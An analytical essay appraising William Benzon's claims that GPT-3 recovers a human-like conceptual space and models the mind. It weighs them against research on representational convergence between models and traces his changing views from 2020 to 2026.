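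Gärdenfors's domains resemble GPT-3's vector space less closely than the shared terms "point" and "dimension" suggest. Each domain has a few dimensions, and each dimension means something. GPT-3's vectors have thousands of dimensions produced by training, and nobody chose any of them to stand for size or hue. The distances between points don't show what each dimension stands for either, because rotating all the axes together changes what each axis measures but leaves every distance the same. A model could therefore arrange colours correctly without having an identifiable hue dimension.

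Chatterjee and Schockaert describe an earlier experiment on colour that comes close to a direct test of Neubig's suggestion. The researchers gave language models a few colour words with their RGB coordinates, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue used to display a colour on a screen, and asked for the coordinates of other colours. The models could have memorised RGB codes from the web, so the researchers also used altered coordinates that kept the same structure. GPT-3 clearly did better than smaller models. A handful of examples served as the "little bit of grounding" Neubig had in mind, although they still represented the colours only as numbers.

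In their own tests, from April 2023, Chatterjee and Schockaert asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 written questions about quality dimensions. On 50 questions about what two things have in common, they marked 37 of ChatGPT's answers and 38 of GPT-4's as fully correct. ChatGPT answered that limousines and crocodiles are both long, a comparison it is unlikely to have read. But it also said that skyscrapers and giraffes both have long necks. On 35 questions that asked for a ranking along a dimension such as size or price, ChatGPT got 17 right and GPT-4 got 26. ChatGPT ranked a lobster as more expensive than a studio flat, apparently because people think of lobster as expensive.

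A system that could read positions off a price axis wouldn't make that mistake. But ChatGPT often had the facts it needed. For example, it ranked fruits wrongly by number of seeds but gave sensible numbers when asked for them. Both models are now old, and the test examined their answers, not their vectors. So it mainly shows that a model can have many facts about a dimension and still fail to order things along it.

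In *Robotic semantics based on conceptual spaces*, the abstract for a lecture in Lublin, Poland, Gärdenfors put Benzon's working paper first on the reading list, with the author's name misspelt as "Benson". He argued there that chatbots such as GPT-3 lack semantic grounding because they can't talk about topics that require a body. To remedy this, he proposed building the semantics of robots on conceptual spaces whose domains mostly come from perception and action. An event, for example, would have one vector for the force that an agent applies and another for the result. Gärdenfors agrees with Benzon about what GPT-3 lacks, but he doesn't endorse the idea that GPT-3 recovers a conceptual space from text, and listing the paper doesn't imply that he does.

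### GPT-3 as a model of the mind

Benzon concludes from the geometry that GPT-3 is a model of the mind, because it is a model of texts and minds produced those texts. In *Interlude* he anticipates the reply that it models only the language, and asks where language comes from and where it resides, if not in the mind. He grants that the model is incomplete, since a mind is fluid and can act on its own, while GPT-3 is static and only reacts to what a user types. But he says GPT-3 models the mind as a plastic battleship models a battleship. The plastic ships he built as a boy were also incomplete, and so are the far more accurate ones a cousin builds.

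The inference needs more support than Benzon gives it. A person who studies a clock's chimes can learn to predict them perfectly and still not know whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery, because the chimes carry information about only some of the clock's features. Similarly, a model of texts can capture whatever features of minds leave traces in text, and it may produce the same text by different means. The ratings that Xu and colleagues collected are consistent with this. GPT-3.5's ratings tracked people's closely on how pleasant words are but poorly on how much people experience things through sight, so it would model some dimensions of the mind well and others badly.

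The battleship kit also differs from GPT-3 in that someone designed it by looking at a battleship, and a boy can check its guns against a photograph. Benzon admits that nobody has an accepted model of human conceptual space "lying around on a shelf", so nobody can check GPT-3 against the original in that way.

Benzon is also careless about which space is supposed to be the model. He proposes GPT-3's "high-dimensional parameter space", but a point in that space is a setting of all 175 billion parameters, so the trained GPT-3 is a single point. He then describes the mind as the set of states that the brain's 86 billion neurons can take. A point now represents a state of the whole brain, though earlier it represented a single signified. The claim makes most sense as a comparison between the vectors GPT-3 uses for words in context and the signifieds in a person's mind. This is a claim about geometry,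 and researchers can test parts of it.

### Same structure or same distances

*Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compares 21 language models with WikiData, a public knowledge base that stores facts as links between items and is distantly related to the networks Phillips drew by hand. Graph-embedding programs had already turned WikiData into a space by placing linked items close together. For each model, the researchers used 16,000 common English words to find the rotation and rescaling that best fitted the model's vectors onto the WikiData space, then tested the fit on another 4,000.

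With the best model, the right item was among the 50 nearest for more than 60% of the test words, compared with 1.25% by chance. The paper labels this model GPT-3, but it was text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model built to produce vectors. Larger models generally fitted better than smaller ones in the same family. Words with several meanings fitted worse, as expected if a single point has to represent every meaning. The best model scored 81% on words with one meaning and 68% on words with four or more.

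So text statistics recover a good part of a structure that people entered link by link. But being among the 50 nearest is a loose standard, which a space could meet even if its distances were badly distorted. The result therefore supports a rough version of "isomorphic" and is little evidence for or against "isometric". WikiData also consists of what people have written down, so matching it doesn't show that the space matches anything outside language.

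Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) compared four families of language models with three kinds of vision model and found that the language models partially converge towards representations isomorphic to those of the vision models. This is striking because a model that has only read about dogs shares no training data with one that has only seen them. Other researchers had already proposed the stronger Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable.

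Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the evidence for this was an artefact, because models with more dimensions and more layers get higher similarity scores even on unrelated data. The researchers took 1,024 pictures with matching texts, shuffled the pairing many times to see what scores arise by chance, and used the results to correct the real scores. They then measured, across 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, how strongly similarity to the vision model correlated with the language model's ability. When similarity was measured by comparing the whole pattern of similarities at once, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. It stayed near 0.85 when similarity was based only on whether two models gave each item the same ten nearest neighbours, so the models agreed on which items were close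 together but not on the distances between them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison changed two things at once, because the local measure ignored distances while the global ones depended on them. They built a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into one tree, then counted the links that two models' trees share. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and more capable models generally shared more. The common structure therefore extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

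You et al. then took distances into account by giving each shared link a weight of exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. A link whose lengths differ by 10% gets a weight of about 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The tree measure kept 83% of its original score at τ = 1, 35% at τ = 0.1 and 5.5% at τ = 0.01, and the neighbour measure fell by similar proportions.

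Some of this fall is automatic, because a stricter test has to give lower scores, and τ = 0.01 is very strict. But the advantage of more capable models also shrank as distances counted for more, which is more informative. As language and vision models become more capable, they grow more alike in structure but much less so in distances, so Neubig's word is the more accurate one.

Language models resemble each other more closely than that. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) found that the vectors for word-pieces often have similar orientations relative to each other in different models. The match is good enough that researchers can take a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal states to change its behaviour, and transfer it to a model with a different number of dimensions. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small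 Language Models* (2026) reports that five small models have nearly identical tables of cosine similarities among 21 emotions. Cosines are quantities, so these results are relevant to whether the geometries are "isometric", but only between models that all learned from text.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* also leaves open where the shared geometry comes from. It offers three explanations: predicting text may lead to this arrangement whatever the model's design, the models may have inherited it from overlapping training data, or it may reflect how human languages encode emotion. Benzon's account requires something like the third. Models trained on separate collections of text, on other languages or on synthetic data could help decide between the explanations, but the study included none.

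## From GPT-3 to ChatGPT: Benzon's remedy, his warning and his later positions

Benzon thought GPT-3 could do little by itself with the structure it recovered from text. He briefly summarizes the last chapter in *GPT-3*, the New Savanna post that announces version 2 of the working paper. There he calls the intelligence of such systems static and reactive, and proposes to "liberate and mobilize" it by giving the systems mental models of the kind researchers in symbolic AI investigated.

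Phillips's hand-drawn network for "capsize" is one such model. A program that also had rules about boats and water could use it to work out that the man in the boat gets wet, even if no text mentions this. In his comment of July 2020, Benzon sided with Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of relying on neural networks alone, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The two had teamed up and wanted to add some symbolic computing to machine learning. Benzon also praised Brooks's walking robot Genghis because it dealt with the physical world. But Genghis is an odd example to support this remedy, because Brooks built it from layers of simple reflexes connecting sensors to legs, and it walked without any central model of the world.

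Being static and being reactive are also separate faults, and explicit models don't obviously fix either. GPT-3 is static because its parameters stay the same after training, whatever a user tells it. It is reactive because it does nothing until somebody types, but Phillips's program also did nothing until somebody gave it a story. Developers have since made language models much less reactive by running them as agents, in a loop that doesn't need a network of concepts. Ordinary software passes the model's output to tools, such as a program that runs code, then returns the results to the model and repeats this until the task is done.

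Benzon changed the remedy after ChatGPT came out. In *Thoughts on the implications of GPT-3, two years ago and now*, he says that adding a symbolic system to a neural one is an interim solution, because the two kinds of computing need different physical implementations. He would rather have the symbols arise from the neural system, as he thinks they do in people, and suspects that this may take new hardware that engineers grow rather than manufacture. He calls the two approaches "incompatible", which is too strong. Gärdenfors had pointed out that either kind of calculation can simulate the other, usually with some extra computation, and a language model that writes and runs a program already uses both.

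Benzon also found a new purpose for symbols. He describes a model trained on much of the internet as a digital wilderness, which people will need the full powers of language to domesticate. For him, aligning an AI with people means matching both its conceptual structure and its values to theirs.

### GPT-42

Benzon called the AI he hoped for GPT-42. It would learn about both the world of computers, its native environment, and the human world, where it would be a foreigner. He noted that GPT-3 could already write code. Millions of years of evolution have prepared people for the human world, but machines start as blank slates, so he wanted each GPT-42 to grow up with a child. It would move to new hardware from time to time, and people would have ethical obligations to it. His friend David Porush reminded him that Neal Stephenson had already imagined such a tutor in the novel *The Diamond Age*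 (1995). In his first weeks with ChatGPT, Benzon found that it could adjust its language for children of various ages. Three-year-olds can't type, but he suspected that existing speech technology was good enough.

Benzon got the order right, since AI became useful to programmers long before anyone raised one alongside a child. He is less convincing about who would be in charge. In 2020 he wrote that people will "necessarily" be in charge in their dealings with GPT-42, but he gave no argument for it. He stood by the comment when he reprinted it, yet a few paragraphs later he called AIs built on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) unpredictable and to some extent uncontrollable. If that is true of ChatGPT, it is hard to see why people would necessarily control its more capable successors.

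### Has the field met its Waterloo?

Benzon's warning that the field may stall has no date and no measure of progress. A community that is already in trouble without noticing can also look successful for a while, so good results alone can't refute him. But two of his sentences from 2020 are more specific, and each sets a condition for getting past the AI of that year. In the preface, he says that to get beyond what GPT-3 had shown "to date", researchers must understand what it is doing, and must therefore think about language and the mind. In his comment, he places GPT-3 at the foot of a steep growth curve and says that climbing it requires rethinking "the whole shebang".

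The field has gone far past it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

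In December 2026, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, described a five-page paper, signed by Anthropic's model Claude, that settles the problem. For decades, mathematicians had wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the zero point. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that doesn't. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

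By Benzon's own account, researchers did not meet his condition first. In *Correcting Cowen's misleading presentation large language models* (2026), he writes that "our knowledge and deep understanding have remained the same" while the sense of what is possible has grown enormously. He explains that the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models trained on more text with more computing power perform better, gave researchers a reason to expect progress without fundamental breakthroughs. If he is right, the field advanced beyond GPT-3 without the understanding he said it needed, and his specific claim from 2020 is false.

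He could reply that text prediction didn't achieve all this alone. Developers have added a great deal since GPT-3:

- Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that succeed, such as a program that passes its tests.
- Training on images gives it some information that text leaves out.
- Tools let it run code and look things up.
- Proof checkers apply the rules of logic to every step of a formal argument.

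Neither the 46% nor the new theorem shows how much each addition contributed, so they can't show that scaling up text prediction would have been enough. In January 2023, Benzon rejected the idea that more parameters, data and computing power would lead all the way to AGI. His claim was narrower than in 2020, and it may well be right.

Of the additions, proof checkers most resemble what Benzon asked for, because they use explicit symbols and rules that people wrote. But the rules are about logic and contain no model of a mind or a boat. For the invariant subspace problem, the AI model found the argument, and the checkers only verified a formal version of it. Training on images provides some of the contact with the world that he thought AI needed. Reinforcement learning, which probably matters a lot for agents, is systematic trial and error and draws little on linguistics.

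Benzon now counts a good deal as symbolic. He points out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess program, combines neural networks with a search through possible moves, and he treats search as central to classical AI. A chess example he quotes from Tyler Cowen would help his case more than he notices. It concerns a program DeepMind described in 2024, which reaches a rating of 2895 in fast games without searching. But the program learned from 15 billion data points, positions that Stockfish had graded using search, so its training still depended on the classical method.

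If adding search makes a system a hybrid, then much of modern AI is already hybrid, and Marcus and Brooks were right to want that. But a search through chess moves isn't a mental model in Phillips's sense, and nobody had to study language to add it. As Benzon broadens the remedy, it gives less support to his warning that a field that ignores language and mind will stall.

A better defence is that the evidence comes from the areas that suit GPT-42 best. Research on AI takes place on computers, and a proof about Hilbert spaces doesn't test physical common sense, such as the fact that wet clothes make it harder to swim. Benzon expected machines to have the most trouble with the physical world, and the results in mathematics and programming don't contradict that.

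He also wanted understanding for the sake of control, which task completion rates don't measure. His example comes from ChatGPT's first weeks, when OpenAI had put considerable effort into stopping it from producing racial slurs or explaining how to hotwire a car, but had not entirely succeeded. He thinks the problem is inherent in deep learning because the world and the minds that write about it are messy, so a model that captures the order in their texts will also take in some of the mess.

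### Walking among dragons

Benzon heard about ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and signed up the next day, not intending to write about it. By 5 January he had 61,580 words of transcripts and a new working paper, again with dragons in its title. He wrote there that he had "crossed the Rubicon" and had been walking among dragons, and that one should describe and analyse them.

He said the experience had changed his outlook but not his ideas. He still believed that deep learning needs symbolic processing and direct interaction with the world. In 2020 he had argued from first principles about a system he had barely used, but now he collected specimens, as a naturalist might. He looked for ChatGPT's strengths because plenty of other people were already looking for its faults.

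In one exercise he looked at how ChatGPT arranges whole blocks of text. The simplest pattern is an alternation, A, B, A, B, in which every A comes from one body of material and every B from another. A more complicated pattern puts an alternation inside a frame:

A (B, C, B, C, …) A′

The closing A′ has to complement the opening A. For example, a story might begin with two friends setting out on a walk, continue with them taking turns talking, and end when they get home. The pattern is the same whatever the friends talk about. Benzon concluded that the model has parameters that govern such structures independently of the words that fill them.

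The transcripts are good evidence that ChatGPT can open a frame, fill it and close it properly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it just strings together words that often co-occur. They are weaker evidence that separate parameters control the frame. To show that, researchers would have to alter parts of the network and see whether the frame breaks while the sentences stay intact.

Benzon used Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to justify working from transcripts. He described competence as the structure of texts and performance as the mechanism that produces them. For Chomsky, competence is what a speaker knows about a language and performance is the actual use of it, so transcripts record performance, from which one has to infer competence.

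The sequel, *Discursive Competence in ChatGPT, More Talking with Dragons* (2023), collects 15 more exercises. By then Benzon had spent 300 to 500 hours with ChatGPT. It correctly sorted words into parts of speech and identified grammatical sentences, but had trouble counting the words in a sentence. It wrote parodies of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan", none of them very good. Benzon plays the trumpet, so he asked about the trumpeter Bud Herseth. ChatGPT could not identify him in one session but did in another. Anyone who had seen only one of these sessions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what information ChatGPT could provide, much as Lacker's single prompt misled people about how GPT-3 handles nonsense.

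### Levels and geometry

In another working paper from 2023, Benzon set aside the word "think" because he thought ChatGPT had broken the idea of thinking, and argued that the model works on several levels. Elsewhere he explained the levels by comparing ChatGPT to a word processor. A word processor, like every other program on a laptop, runs by fetching and executing one instruction after another, so describing it that way doesn't explain how it checks spelling. He thinks saying that ChatGPT predicts the next word is just as unhelpful. But programmers wrote everything between the word processor's instructions and its menus, whereas nobody wrote what lies between ChatGPT's parameters and its stories.

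One reader objected that nobody knows how these models work and that anything beyond the known mathematics was guesswork. Benzon replied by citing 2020 work by Christopher Manning and colleagues, who had looked inside BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They found that it had learned, without being explicitly taught, much of what linguists describe, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, and which person a pronoun refers to. Benzon granted that BERT is a different kind of model and that a story is more than a long sentence.

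Benzon returned to Gärdenfors's geometry as a possible account of the middle level of ChatGPT. Gärdenfors puts pattern recognition at the bottom, geometrical operations on concepts in the middle, and rule-following with symbols at the top. Benzon put ChatGPT's neural network at the bottom and its storytelling at the top. For the middle, he drew on Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, who had traced how GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, continued the phrase "The best thing about AI". Each added word moved the text to a new point in a space. Wolfram found no obvious law behind the path, though the likely next words fanned out in a more or less definite direction. Benzon wondered whether such directions are what Gärdenfors has in mind, but said only that the idea sounded "in the right ballpark". He was right to be cautious, because a direction in which the text moves isn't yet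 a quality dimension such as size or hue.

Placing ChatGPT's storytelling on the symbolic level weakens the case for Benzon's 2020 remedy. If a network trained on text already behaves symbolically, there is less need to supply symbols from outside. ChatGPT might even be an early case of symbols arising from the neural system, as Benzon had hoped a few months earlier.

*World, mind, and learnability* develops the working paper's chapter on mind and world. Benzon argues there that the world didn't have to be learnable, but if it weren't, animals couldn't survive in it. He says its learnable structure, which he calls metaphysical, shapes minds, which leave traces of it in text, where a machine can find it. The argument from survival only shows that creatures with senses can learn enough to stay alive. As a commenter pointed out, the world might be predictable roughly but not in finer detail.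 Survival also doesn't show that text records enough of the structure. To show that, Benzon needs the sort of evidence that comes from comparing models with people.

In the same notes, he describes a language model as an associative memory. A prompt calls up a word, the word joins the prompt, and the two together call up the next one. He thinks people work differently, with a "propositional engine" that states things explicitly and runs on top of something more like an analogue device. On this view, statistical learning substitutes for an explicit model that nobody knows how to build. He keeps the old preference for symbolic AI but better explains why the substitute works.

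Benzon also claims that a text's path through a space of word vectors "necessarily mirrors" the path its author's brain took while writing. It doesn't, because authors revise. If someone writes the last paragraph first and then cuts half of it, the order of the words doesn't show this.

### Benzon in 2026

In *The Paradox of Contemporary AI* (February 2026), Benzon called the last 15 years of machine learning a profound intellectual success. He said the failure was institutional, because scaling had crowded out other approaches. In an article for the website 3 Quarks Daily, he compared investing in AI to buying shares in a whaling voyage whose captain knows all about ships but little about whales.

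By March Benzon was describing the field's success more narrowly. *Brave New World* (2026) gives the tentative title of a new 3 Quarks Daily piece, which credits the field with an "engineering success". By June he was saying that researchers had crossed a threshold in performance but not in understanding. "We have purchased performance at the cost of ignorance", he writes, and attributes the formulation to Martin Kay, who had complained of "ignorance models" years before GPT-3.

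That goes too far. Manning's work on BERT, which Benzon cites, added to what people know about language models, and so did the mathematics that explains why the names of the months form a circle. These findings mostly explain models that already existed, so they don't support the claim that progress had to wait for them.

The June essay also undercuts the working paper's claim that GPT-3 is a model of the mind. Benzon now objects to Cowen's description of language models as models of language and reasoning. He says they turn input into output by unknown means, and that until somebody understands how, we can learn almost nothing about language or reasoning from them. He doesn't mention that he once argued for something close to Cowen's view. The two positions are compatible if GPT-3 is a model of the mind that nobody can interpret yet, but such a model would not yet help explain the mind.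 In *The Origins of LLMs* (2026), he doubts that ChatGPT has changed many people's conception of intelligence, although in 2020 he had asked readers to change theirs.

Benzon's warning has shifted from science to investment. In *Surprise!* (2026), he argues that executives and venture capitalists captured the field because they understand scaling, and he asks what happens to their investments if Marcus is right that scaling isn't enough. This version of the warning is easier to test, because investors eventually learn whether they made money. It is also closer to what happened to machine translation, where funding stopped when results fell short of promises.

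Benzon now expects the science to take 30 years or more. He compares GPT-3 to Columbus reaching the Caribbean in 1492, three centuries before Lewis and Clark crossed North America to the Pacific. He put the estimate to ChatGPT, which called it realistic and divided the decades into stages, but a chatbot's agreement is poor evidence for a forecast. In the 1970s he expected that a computer would be able to read Shakespeare within about twenty years, which is another reason for caution. He admits in *The Origins of LLMs* that nobody knows what these systems will be doing next year, let alone in ten years. That is hard to reconcile with his February post, where he says flatly that existing architectures "aren't sufficient".
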